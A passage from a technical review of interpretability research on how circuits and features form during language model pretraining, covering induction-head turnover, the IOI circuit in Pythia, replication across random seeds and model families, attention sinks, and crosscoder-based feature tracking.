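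The similarity for Pythia 1B is calculated from only a few heads. Judging by the paper's lists, five heads passed at step 3,000 and three (L4H4, L7H0 and L7H1) passed at the end. Two of the six distinct heads, L4H4 and L7H1, passed both times, so the similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. One of the three heads that dropped out, L5H7, fell from 164 to about the threshold of 50. If it had finished just above 50, the similarity would have been 3/6, or 0.5.

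The same similarity value can also result from different changes. In OLMo 1B, 0.33 means that two heads joined a single early one and none dropped out. OLMoE lost its two strongest early induction heads, which fell from 165 to 3 and from 156 to 1. The similarity stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 across thresholds from 30 to 100, so the finding of turnover doesn't depend on using a threshold of 50. The exact value does depend on the threshold, and also on which checkpoint is used first. Xu's Pythia checkpoints also have a gap before step 3,000, so they could miss heads that formed and faded within it.

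A head can lose its induction attention pattern and still contribute to induction. To test for this, Xu removed groups of heads and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost at completing A B ... A with B on random tokens. Xu compared this loss with the loss from removing random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Model | Heads removed | What they became | Change at the early checkpoint | Change at the end |
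|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | The three that dropped out | First-token heads | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia 1B | The final circuit | Induction heads | – | −3.8 |
| OLMoE | All that dropped out | Mixed | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE | L10H2 alone | First-token head | – | −0.3 |
| OLMoE | L6H1 alone | Duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE | Those that joined late | Induction heads | −1.7 | −4.3 |

The heads that Pythia 1B lost had mattered early in training, but by the end they attended mostly to the first token of the text and no longer mattered. In OLMoE, L10H2 also became a first-token head and stopped mattering, but L6H1 became a duplicate-token head and continued to matter.

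Xu concludes that detecting duplicates is a step in induction, and that L6H1 therefore changed roles within the circuit instead of leaving it. Another OLMoE head, L3H15, supports this: it was a duplicate-token head throughout and never an induction head, yet removing it lowered the score by 3.2 points. But the two-head mechanism that Olsson and colleagues described has no duplicate-detection step, and the ablations show only that these heads affect the test, not what they contribute. Only OLMoE had heads that changed in this way, and Xu had one training run of each model.

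The ablations also cast doubt on Xu's statement that the ability is stable. Removing heads at step 3,000 lowered Pythia 1B's accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, so the intact model must have completed at least 10.2% of the sequences. At the end of training, it completed about 4%. The ability therefore weakened on this test while the heads changed, though copying in ordinary text may have been more stable.

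None of the first-token heads dropped out, and their number grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia 1B, from 11 to 202 in OLMo 1B and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. Turnover therefore isn't a general property of attention heads in these models.

### A wrong preference before the circuit works

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, looked at IOI during the period before Pythia models can do it. They compared the logits of the two names at the end of the prompt:

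$$\text{LD} = \ell(\text{correct name}) - \ell(\text{repeated name}).$$

Accuracy is the share of prompts for which LD is positive, so guessing gives 50%. Pythia 160M's accuracy fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, after 4.2 billion tokens. The 410M model's fell to 29.3% at the same step, and the 1B model's to 36.3% at step 1,000. All three later rose to nearly 100%.

Over the same period, the 160M model's loss on a fixed sample of the Pile kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000, so a loss curve would not have revealed the problem. At step 2,000, the model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, but its top choice was neither name on 98.7% of prompts.

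#### Finding where the preference arises

In the first experiment, Dahiya and Blondin used activation patching to replace the model's internal state at the second "John" with its state from a prompt that had a different name there. At step 2,000, this raised the 160M model's average LD from −0.75 to +0.20. In the finished model, the same replacement lowered it from +3.79 to −0.33. The original state at that position therefore hurt the model's performance early in training, but the finished model needed it.

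Random vectors of the same size had almost the same effects, so the effects came from disrupting the original state rather than from the new name. Random replacements at three other positions, including the first "John", had large effects, but none of these effects changed direction between step 2,000 and the end of training.

#### Testing the copying heads

To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head's output, one at a time, at the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy. They kept the heads whose replacement made the model favor the correct name more, which were 21 of the 144 heads in Pythia 160M. Without changing this set, they then tested it on prompts with different names and sentence templates.

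The test, a control-mean replacement, replaced each head's output at the end of the prompt with that head's average output at the end of many separate prompts in which no name was repeated. It used an average because an output from any single prompt would have carried a particular rival name, which could have produced an improvement by itself. The replacement raised LD by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M and 0.38 in the 1B.

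This shows that the heads' outputs were harmful, but not that the heads were copying. To test for copying, the researchers changed only what these heads read at the first "John", substituting another name. In the 160M model, the logit of "John" fell by 2.0 and the logit of the substituted name rose by 2.3, as expected if the heads copy whatever name they read.

Another intervention removed a direction in the model's state that distinguishes repeated names from new ones, and accuracy fell further, from 31.7% to as low as 23.0%. A probe could have found this direction and made it look like the cause of the wrong preference, but the drop in accuracy rules that out.

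#### Following the suppressing head

In the finished 160M model, removing L8H9 lowers IOI performance more than removing any other head. L8H9 attends to the second "John" and lowers the probability of "John". Earlier in training, when accuracy was lowest, it did almost none of this.

| Step | Tokens | Loss on Pile text | L8H9's attention to the second "John" | L8H9's direct effect on the logit of "John" |
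|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1B | 3.73 | 2% | −0.02 |
| 2,000 | 4.2B | 3.14 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 6.3B | 2.96 | 85% | −1.34 |
| 5,000 | 10.5B | 2.80 | 69% | −4.59 |
| 143,000 | 300B | – | 93% | −6.22 |

The researchers then transplanted the finished head's weights into the same head at step 2,000 and changed nothing else. LD rose from −0.75 to +0.85. Since the finished model's LD is 3.79, the transplant closed this share of the gap:

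$$\frac{0.849 - (-0.753)}{3.790 - (-0.753)} = 0.353.$$

The equivalent transplants closed 68% of the gap in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B. Accuracy rose to 69% in the 160M model, 89% in the 410M and 81% in the 1B. What this one head learns is therefore enough to reverse the preference on most prompts, but the head isn't the whole circuit, since the finished 160M model still chooses correctly on 78% of prompts without L8H9.

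Dahiya and Blondin conclude that copying develops before the suppression that limits it. They don't establish why. Suppression may be useful only once there is copying to suppress, or the order may come from the training text.

#### Checking other runs

The researchers examined nine more 160M runs from PolyPythias and found the same drop in accuracy in all of them, with lows between 14.7% and 36.3%. Replacing the second mention with a different name raised LD in every run. They didn't look for the copying heads in these runs, so they replicated the behaviour and its dependence on repetition but not the mechanism.

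Dahiya and Blondin (2026) also trained their own 160M model to get finer timing. According to its model card, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, they trained it for 10,000 steps on the deduplicated Pile and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps between steps 100 and 3,000. Its accuracy was lowest at step 2,850. This is compatible with the official model's low at step 2,000, because the official model's true minimum could lie anywhere between the neighbouring checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 3,000.

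The retrained model provides the best evidence about timing but the weakest about heads. Control-mean replacement raised its LD by only 0.18, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.362. The researchers also compared the chosen heads with 200 sets of similar heads from the same layers. On the prompts used for this comparison, the chosen set raised LD by 0.319 and the best of the 200 by 0.316. The gap was much larger in the official 160M model, where the chosen set raised LD by 1.09 and the best comparison set by 0.06.

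Results from other model families support the broad pattern. In two GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers trained independently, information about the repeated name was harmful at step 1,500 and useful at the end. The heads that later became suppressing heads had almost no effect at step 1,500, and the suppressing head differed between the two runs. The early effect was much smaller in OLMo 1B. At the early checkpoint, accuracy was 43.7%, and patching the second mention raised LD by only 0.04. In the finished model, the same patch lowered LD by 5.1.

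### Do the IOI results conflict?

Dahiya and Blondin's findings concern an earlier period of training than the one in which Tigges and colleagues reported a stable algorithm, so the two results don't contradict each other. Tigges and colleagues scored the algorithm only at checkpoints where every type of head had already appeared in the circuit. The drop in accuracy was over well before the first score they plotted.

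The two studies also agree about the finished model, though they identified L8H9 by different methods. Dahiya and Blondin found it by removing heads one at a time, and it is the only copy-suppression head that helps the correct name in Tigges and colleagues' diagram of the Pythia 160M circuit.

Comparing the papers' lists of heads shows that five of the 21 early copying heads are also among the 14 heads in Tigges and colleagues' final circuit, where chance would give about two. That circuit includes L4H6 and L4H11 as induction heads, L6H6 as an S-inhibition head, and L8H2 and L10H7 as name-movers. Dahiya and Blondin found that the copying heads as a group eventually became helpful in this model, so at least some of them stayed in use while their effect on the task reversed.

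Tigges and colleagues concluded that name-mover and copy-suppression heads were probably responsible for the improvement in IOI, because these heads appear during or just before it. That inference needs qualifying. L4H6 became a name-mover at about 4 billion tokens, when accuracy was lowest, and was then one of the five heads that most strongly favoured the wrong name. Their test for name-movers measures whether a head would copy a name if it attended to it, but not which name it attends to, so the score can rise while the head makes the model worse at the task.

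A check for persistence should therefore start before the model can do the task and use a measure that can be negative, such as LD. It should search for the circuit's heads at each checkpoint, as well as tracing the heads found at the final checkpoint back through earlier ones. Removing the same heads at an early and a late checkpoint shows whether their effect has changed.

### A circuit whose parts appear in sequence

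A circuit can also gain parts long after its first ones form. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied how models use examples in a prompt to assign arbitrary labels to sentences. A prompt might label sentences about food "foo" and praise for films "bar", then give a new sentence about food for the model to label.

In the circuit found in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, middle-layer heads record at each label the class of the preceding sentence. Later heads compare the new sentence's class with these records and copy the matching label. If no label in the prompt has repeated, these later heads attend mostly to the first token instead, and the model tends not to output a label.

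Gao and Gao then tested six checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and five of OLMo 2 7B. They used 30 prompts in which two labels each appeared twice and 30 in which four labels each appeared once.

| Ability | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | Present at the first checkpoint, 21B tokens | Present at the first checkpoint, 42B tokens |
| Withholding a label when none repeats | Appears between 315B and 839B | Present at the first checkpoint, 42B tokens |
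| Choosing the label by the sentence's class | Never appears | Present by 630B |

The paper describes a fixed order in which models learn to copy, then to withhold, then to choose by class. This order is plausible, because a model has to be able to copy a label before it can copy the right one, but no single model shows the full sequence. The 1B model learned to copy before it learned to withhold, but it never learned to choose by class. The 7B model learned to choose by class last, but it already had the other two abilities at its first checkpoint. The evidence for choosing by class is also weak, since at 630 billion tokens the 7B model was right on about 20 of the 30 prompts without repeated labels.

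Pythia has the early checkpoints that OLMo 2 lacks, but Gao and Gao couldn't use it here because Pythia 1.4B performed at chance at all six checkpoints they tested.

The effect of some components also changed direction during OLMo 2 7B's training. At early checkpoints, removing the duplicate-token heads made the model more likely to give a label when none had repeated. In the finished model, removing them made this less likely. Studying only the finished model would give the wrong account of what these heads did earlier.

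Gao and Gao also found that the heads can persist through instruction tuning. They took 189 heads identified in the base version of Qwen3-4B and tested them in the instruction-tuned version, using ordinary words as labels. In both versions, they split the model's preference into a part that followed the examples and a part that followed the words' meanings. Both parts were about 2.5 times as strong after tuning. The 189 heads alone preserved 79% of the part that followed the examples, while a random set of the same size preserved none.

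## Repeating a result across random seeds, corpora and model families

The Pythia models in each set, standard or deduplicated, were trained on the same text in the same order, with the same pattern of raising and then lowering the learning rate. When a circuit forms at the same step in every size, the sizes therefore don't count as separate confirmations. If a patch of unusually repetitive text near step 900 triggered the circuit, it would do so at every size. Agreement among sizes shows that a result doesn't depend on one width, depth or set of initial weights, but it can't rule out the text or the training recipe as the cause. The studies that dated induction heads in five, six and seven Pythia models thus rest on at most two sequences of training text, one from the standard Pile and one from the deduplicated Pile.

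### Fifty Pythia runs

EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds 45 training runs and about 7,000 checkpoints to the suite, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters. The new runs use the same standard Pile, code and training settings as the originals. Each seed sets the initial weights and the contents of the batches. The data is shuffled before it is cut into windows, so both the windows and their order differ between seeds. A quirk in the training text at one step of a run is therefore unlikely to recur at the same step in another.

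To measure agreement between runs, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of multiple-choice questions that two models answer alike and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. They compared each new run with the original run of the same size (which, at 14M and 31M, was a model trained on deduplicated text). Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from around step 10,000. On four-option questions with a chance agreement of 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Accuracy was generally similar across seeds, so two runs can earn the same score while answering more than a third of the questions differently.

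The researchers suspect that all the models began with the same wrong default answers, so the early peak probably doesn't reflect shared learning. They scored no checkpoints between steps 3,000 and 13,000, so the step at which agreement settled is approximate.

The paper describes an "initial" learning phase from step 1,000 to 10,000 and a "critical" one from 10,000 to 100,000. The evidence for the initial phase is good. Probes for seven properties of text, including parts of speech and sentiment, began to improve near step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The probe curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. The evidence that models improve most during the critical phase is weaker, because benchmark accuracy fell in that phase at every size except 410M.

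New seeds also can't show whether the learning-rate schedule causes the phases, because all 50 runs share that schedule and any phase it caused would look the same in every seed. The probe directions changed fastest near step 2,000, around the end of warm-up, and then more slowly as the learning rate fell.

Gaps between checkpoints can make runs look more alike than they are. When Aoyama and colleagues trained small models three times each, the onset of induction heads had a standard deviation of at most about 16%. For an onset near step 400, that is about 64 steps, but the nearest Pythia checkpoints are at steps 256 and 512. The onset could fall between those two checkpoints in all of ten seeds and still differ by more than 64 steps from one seed to another.

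### Two runs that went wrong

Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model had sudden spikes in their loss, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. None of the other 48 runs showed both. Two failures in the ten 410M runs are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely, because the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

Van der Wal and colleagues looked in the weights for early signs of unstable training. They calculated statistics such as the weights' overall size and spread at each checkpoint, then fitted a hidden Markov model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order. Long before their benchmark scores fell, the two unstable runs entered one state too early and skipped the state that usually follows it.

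The time each 410M run spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy, but this is weak evidence of predictive power because the regression used five counts to fit ten scores, two of which were far from the rest. A reliable prediction from a partial run required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so nobody can yet use this method to discard a bad run early.

The 410M runs were also less regular than the 160M runs. The first change of state always came at step 2,000 in the 160M runs, but in the 410M runs, excluding the two unstable seeds, it came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps. There are no extra seeds above 410M, so it would be risky to assume that the 1B or 6.9B model is as repeatable as the small ones.

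### Separating the initial weights from the data order

If an onset shifts between two of the 45 runs, the cause could be either the initial weights or the training text. EleutherAI's collection page lists six further 160M runs that can be used to separate the two. Pythia Paths concludes that the public seed runs can't separate them, which is true of the runs in the paper but not of these six.

| Runs | Initial weights | Training text | What a difference between runs can show |
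|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia sizes within one set | Vary, along with size | Same order | Effect of size and initial weights together |
| Seeds 1 to 9, at five sizes | Vary | Varies | Total effect of the seed |
| 160M weight-seed 1 to 3 | Vary | Same as the original | Effect of the initial weights |
| 160M data-seed 1 to 3 | Same as the original | Varies | Effect of the data order and packing |
| OLMo 2 1B and its early re-run | Same | Apparently the same | Effect of hardware and software noise |

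Ai2's OLMo 2 pair shows how much two runs can differ under identical settings. A small difference between two Pythia runs with different weight seeds could arise in the same way, rather than from the change of seed, but Pythia has no pair of runs with identical settings from which to measure this variation.

Three runs plus the original give only four values for each factor. If onsets are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from four runs extends from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. The six runs could therefore show that data order matters far more than initial weights, but not that it matters slightly more. Because each run changes only one factor from the original, they also can't show whether a given data order has the same effect with other initial weights.

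### Timing repeats better than position

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways in which circuits in two models can match: their components may do the same job, develop at the same time, sit in the same place, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space. A result can repeat in one of these ways but not in another.

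Trott tested the timing and position of previous-token heads in nine seeds each of Pythia 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, using ten English stories of about 1,000 words as test text. A head's score on a sentence was the average share of attention from each token after the first to the token just before it. Trott followed the highest-scoring head at 16 checkpoints, 12 of them at or before step 1,000.

The timing was very consistent. Strong previous-token attention emerged at around step 1,000, and a single smooth curve of training step alone explained 95% of the variation across all models and seeds. The average correlation between two runs was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. These correlations are a lenient test, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise will be highly correlated. Trott still found that previous-token attention began rising earlier,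 rose more steeply and reached higher scores in larger models.

Position varied much more. In the 14M model, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and their positions agreed even less across model sizes. A head's number within its layer can't be compared across seeds, because swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged. A replication should search every head in each new model. Dahiya and Blondin did not do this when they confirmed the early drop in IOI accuracy in nine further 160M runs.

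Trott measured attention and did no ablations, so the study doesn't establish that these heads do the same job in every run. It also doesn't establish whether they form before induction heads, as the two-head mechanism requires. The reported onsets overlap, and studies have used different tests to date the two kinds of head. Scoring both kinds of head in the same nine seeds, at the same checkpoints, would test the order.

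### The same behaviour without the same parts

Changing the random seed leaves the corpus and architecture unchanged. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, varied both. They examined 1,418 checkpoints from Pythia, PolyPythias, two sizes of GPT-2 trained on the web corpus OpenWebText, and 18 models of their own.

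Their own models, called Parc, allow a cleaner comparison than most. The researchers trained three architectures with six seeds each: a 160M Pythia, a 130M Mamba and a 169M RWKV. Mamba and RWKV carry forward a running summary of the text and have no standard attention heads. For each seed, all three architectures read the same OpenWebText sequences at the same steps, with the same tokenizer. Training lasted 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, and produced 73 checkpoints per model.

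At each checkpoint, the researchers tried to predict the probability that the model gave to a word $w$ in a context $c$ from three simple quantities:

$$\log p_{\text{model}}(w \mid c) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log p_1(w) + \beta_5 \log p_5(w \mid c) + \beta_s\,\text{sim}(w,c).$$

Here $p_1$ is the word's frequency in a training corpus, $p_5$ is its probability given the previous four words, and sim measures how close its meaning is to that of the context. In every model, the weight on word frequency rose sharply, then fell while the weight on the longer word sequences grew, and finally both began to level off. When the frequency effect peaked, the three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variation.

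From step 80, the word probabilities of any two Parc models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when the architectures differed. This is strong evidence that the sequence of phases doesn't depend on attention, but poor evidence about circuits, because models with quite different parts can produce nearly the same curve. Finding a Pythia behaviour in OLMo therefore doesn't show that OLMo has the same circuit behind it.

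The timing was less consistent than the sequence. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier, but GPT-2 models of the larger size entered later. Only two GPT-2 sizes were compared, which is a small sample. Counting tokens instead of steps doesn't remove the difference between families, because the OpenWebText models generally entered the phases in fewer steps than Pythia and used only a quarter as many tokens per step. Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads form predicts about twice as many steps at the Parc batch and context sizes, so it shouldn't be used to date other changes.

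Michaelov and colleagues caution that their non-transformer models are small and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens. Their results cover the period in which induction heads form, but not the later changes visible in the long OLMo runs.

### Why two families are hard to compare

Heads that attend mostly to the first token are called attention sinks. Xu's *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compares how sinks spread in three models. The table gives the share of all heads whose attention to the first token was at least 30 times the baseline. The Pythia figure at 21 billion tokens comes from the paper's counts by layer.

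| Tokens | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6B | 10.9% | – | – |
| 20B to 23B | 29.7% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| 52B | – | 0.0% | – |
| 80B | 46.1% | – | – |
| 104B to 117B | – | 7.4% | 42.2% |
| 264B | – | 70.3% | – |
| 300B | 57.8% (end) | – | – |
| 419B | – | – | 50.8% |
| End of longer runs | – | 80.9% | 75.8% |

Xu describes the rise as gradual in Pythia and OLMoE, and as a sharp phase transition in OLMo 1B. The paper says the jump from 7.4% to 70.3% occurred between adjacent published checkpoints, but the two checkpoints, at steps 56,000 and 126,000, are adjacent only in Xu's sample. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) announces a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which would put 69 others between them. The interval covers 147 billion tokens, about half of Pythia's training run.

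Whether OLMo's rise was sharper also depends on whether it is measured per token or per doubling of tokens. Between 6 and 21 billion tokens, Pythia's share grew by about 1.3 percentage points per billion tokens, three times OLMo's average rate during the jump. Per doubling of tokens, OLMo's rise was five times as steep as Pythia's. These averages don't show how the share changed within each interval. Measuring OLMo every 10,000 steps from step 60,000 to 120,000 would show more detail and need only seven more checkpoints.

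Explaining the difference is harder. Xu attributes the contrast between OLMo and OLMoE to architecture, on the assumption that both trained on DCLM. Ai2's model card confirms that OLMo 1B trained on Dolma 1.7 instead, so the corpus could also be responsible. Pythia and OLMo differ in several ways:

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The Pile | Dolma 1.7, with a higher-quality subset at the end |
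| Attention heads | 128 | 256 |
| Layer design | Heads and MLP in parallel | Heads, then MLP |
| Batch | 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens | About 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens |
| Length of training | 300B tokens | 3.05T tokens |
| Position in the run at 264B tokens | 88% complete | 9% complete |

The last row matters because of the learning rate. By 264 billion tokens, Pythia's learning rate had fallen close to its minimum, while OLMo's was probably still near its peak, if the 1B model followed a schedule like the one the model card gives for the 7B.

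Experiments that change one setting at a time suggest which differences matter. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained small Llama-style models on 5 billion tokens of the Pile. They counted a head as a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. In the standard setup, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and 18% of heads were sinks by the end of training.

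A lower learning rate delayed the sinks and made them weaker, even with extra training steps to compensate. Raising weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of sinks from 15% to 41%. Much higher settings reduced the share almost to zero but also harmed the model. Training repeatedly on a much smaller set of text removed the sinks. Changing only the batch size had no effect, and sinks still formed with six ways of encoding token positions and with a different placement of the normalisation step.

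Gu and colleagues also identified a likely reason for sinks. Standard attention requires a head's weights to add up to one, so a head must attend somewhere even when no token is useful. Removing that constraint from a 1B model reduced the share of sinks from 45% to about 2%, with little change in loss.

These small models developed sinks after only 1 to 2 billion tokens, so a Llama-style design doesn't by itself explain why OLMo had none after 52 billion. The studies used different thresholds and test texts, but the result makes the learning rate, weight decay and corpus more likely explanations than batch size. To identify the cause, someone would have to train matched models that differ in only one of these settings.

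### A minimum replication

For a claim about an early circuit in Pythia, the public models allow a reasonable test without any new training:

1. Decide what must match (function, timing or layer), then fix the measure, thresholds, checkpoints and rules for excluding runs. Pythia Paths also recommends reporting failed and missing evaluations.
2. Develop the test on the original Pythia 160M, and keep seeds 1 to 9 for the replication. Score every head in each run at the six checkpoints from step 128 to step 3,000, and at the end.
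3. Ablate the heads found in each run, and compare the effect with that of random heads from the same layers.
4. Repeat the measurements on the six runs that separate initial weights from data order.
5. Repeat them on the 410M seeds, reporting the results with and without seeds 3 and 4.
6. Test a second corpus and recipe with the six Parc models that use Pythia's architecture. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts induction heads at about step 780 in these models, well within their 4,000 steps. For changes after 2 billion tokens, use the OLMo 2 1B re-run.

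If the result repeated in all nine held-out seeds, the failure rate could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. With only three seeds, it could be as high as 63%.

| Outcome | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| Repeats across Pythia sizes, with no other seeds tested | The result doesn't depend on one size, but may depend on the shared text or recipe |
| Repeats across the 160M seeds | The result is typical of this size, corpus and recipe |
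| Timing repeats but layers differ | The date generalises, but the heads must be found again in each model |
| Behaviour repeats but ablations don't | The models share a behaviour, perhaps with different circuits |
| Onset moves much more with the data seed than with the weight seed | Data order affects timing, so the text before onset is worth examining |
| Repeats in Pythia but not in Parc or OLMo | The result is limited to some conditions, but the cause is unknown |
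| Repeats in Pythia, Parc and OLMo, including the ablations | The circuit is robust to the differences among these families |

Model families differ in many ways, which makes a finding more convincing when it holds across them but makes a mismatch hard to explain, because any of the differences could be responsible. Researchers who find a mismatch should therefore check the measurement first, looking at whether a lower threshold removes the mismatch and whether the second family has a checkpoint early enough to show the onset.

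## Following features from one checkpoint to the next

An attention head has a fixed position in the model, such as layer 4, head 6, so a researcher can measure the same head at every checkpoint even if its function changes. A feature is a direction in the model's activations with no fixed position to look up, so a researcher has to find it again at each checkpoint before claiming that it appeared, lasted or faded.

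### Why separate dictionaries don't line up

Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of thousands of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. The numbering is arbitrary, so if researchers train one autoencoder on activations from step 1,000 and another on activations from step 2,000, feature 12 might respond to plural nouns in the first and to semicolons in the second.

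One way to follow features across checkpoints is to pair up those that look alike. In a study of Pythia 70M, *sparse features through time* reports that features from autoencoders trained on different checkpoints can be matched, and that simpler features appear earlier in training.

A feature with no match is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked it at one checkpoint or the dictionary for that checkpoint may have left it out. Dictionaries trained with different seeds learn partly different features, as He, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Read Out*. Matching two such dictionaries from the same checkpoint would show how many features go unmatched when the model hasn't changed.

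### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning a single dictionary from several checkpoints together. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used one to follow features through pretraining. For each token, the crosscoder takes the activation $x_c$ from every checkpoint $c$ and combines them into one list of feature strengths:

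$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c} W_{\text{enc}}^{c}\,x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big).$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation with a separate decoder, $\hat{x}_c = W_{\text{dec}}^{c} f + b_{\text{dec}}^{c}$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{c} \lVert x_c - \hat{x}_c \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{c}\sum_i f_i\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{c} \rVert.$$

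The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active features to keep their number small. Column $i$ of a decoder, $W_{\text{dec},i}^{c}$, is the direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$. Because all checkpoints share the strengths $f_i$, feature 12 is the same feature at every checkpoint, although its direction and length can change.

The length, or decoder norm, gives a simple measure of when a feature is present. For two checkpoints,

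$$\text{RelDec}_i = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{c_2} \rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{c_1} \rVert + \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{c_2} \rVert}.$$

Norms of 0.2 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.6 at the later one give 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75, so the feature belongs mostly to the later checkpoint. A value near 0 means the feature has faded, and a value near 0.5 means it has lasted.

The crosscoder's training objective can distort this measure in two ways. The penalty favors shrinking a weak feature's decoder to zero, which can make the feature look absent. The crosscoder also gives each feature only one activation strength per token, shared by all checkpoints, so it can't represent a feature that gradually comes to respond to more words. It would probably show a narrow feature fading while a broader one appears.

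Decoder norms also don't show whether the model uses a feature for a given task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measured each feature's indirect effect (IE), which is how much removing the feature changes

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong word}) - \log p(\text{correct word}).$$

A positive effect means that the feature was helping the model choose the correct word. To avoid removing thousands of features one at a time, they estimated the effects from gradients. The relative indirect effect compares two checkpoints:

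$$\text{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{c_2}|}{|\text{IE}_i^{c_1}| + |\text{IE}_i^{c_2}|}.$$

With three checkpoints, each feature gets three shares that add up to one.

As a check, the researchers ablated the ten most important features for each task one by one and measured the actual effects. The ratio of these effects between checkpoints had an average rank correlation of about 0.95 with RelIE in both Pythia and OLMo, against 0.79 and 0.84 with RelDec. This shows that the gradient estimates are good, but it isn't independent evidence about what the features represent, because RelIE estimates the same quantity that the ablations measure.

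RelIE uses absolute values, so it hides changes in the direction of a feature's effect. A feature that favoured the wrong word early in training and the correct word later could look like a stable, shared feature. Dahiya and Blondin found this kind of reversal in the heads that copy names, so a study of features should report signed effects too.

### From word forms to grammar

Bayazit and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B and the July 2024 OLMo 1B. They used 3,577 prompts from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. After "The octopi", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Harder prompts put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The granddaughters of every customer". Each crosscoder learned 16,384 features from the middle layer, using 400 million tokens of text.

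The researchers chose checkpoints around large changes in accuracy or in the activations. For Pythia, they used checkpoints labeled 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. These labels fit steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000 if each step is rounded to 2 million tokens, so "286 billion" is the finished model, which had trained on 300 billion. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% at the 128 million checkpoint to over 90% at the 4 billion checkpoint. For OLMo, they used checkpoints at 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion and 3.05 trillion tokens.

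Their main Pythia crosscoder covered the last three checkpoints. The table gives examples from the ten features with the largest effects at each one.

| When the feature mattered | What it responded to |
|---|---|
| 1B and 4B tokens | The word endings "-ans" and "-ists", singular nouns after "This" |
| 1B tokens and the end | "man", "woman", newlines |
| Mainly 4B tokens | Regular plurals, plural nouns for people, compound nouns |
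| Mainly the end | Prepositions, nouns formed from verbs, names, newlines |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models move from detecting particular word forms to detecting grammatical categories, and that this shift continues after accuracy levels off. The plural features at 4 billion tokens fit this account well, but the later evidence is more mixed. Of the nine features that mattered mainly at the end of Pythia's training, three detect names, two detect newlines and one has no clear interpretation.

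The order in which individual features mattered also differed between the models. A detector for nouns formed from verbs mattered mainly at the end in Pythia, but only at the earliest of the three checkpoints (4 billion tokens) in OLMo's main crosscoder. Of the seven features that mattered mainly at the end in OLMo, three detect newlines and two have no interpretation. The paper acknowledges that surface-level detectors may persist more in OLMo.

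The authors interpreted the features themselves, mostly from the text that activated each one most strongly, without seeing the RelIE values. This reduces the risk of fitting the labels to the expected order. However, the crosscoder captured the finished model less well than the checkpoint at 1 billion tokens. Replacing Pythia's activations with their reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens and 0.54 nats at the end, so some important late features may be missing from the dictionary.

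Other studies broadly support a simple-to-complex order. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) also used crosscoders, including on Pythia 160M. They found that most features begin to form around the same point in training and that more complex patterns emerge later. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used sparse autoencoders and report that features for particular subjects emerge at identifiable model sizes and points in training.

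### How the choice of checkpoints can create a pattern

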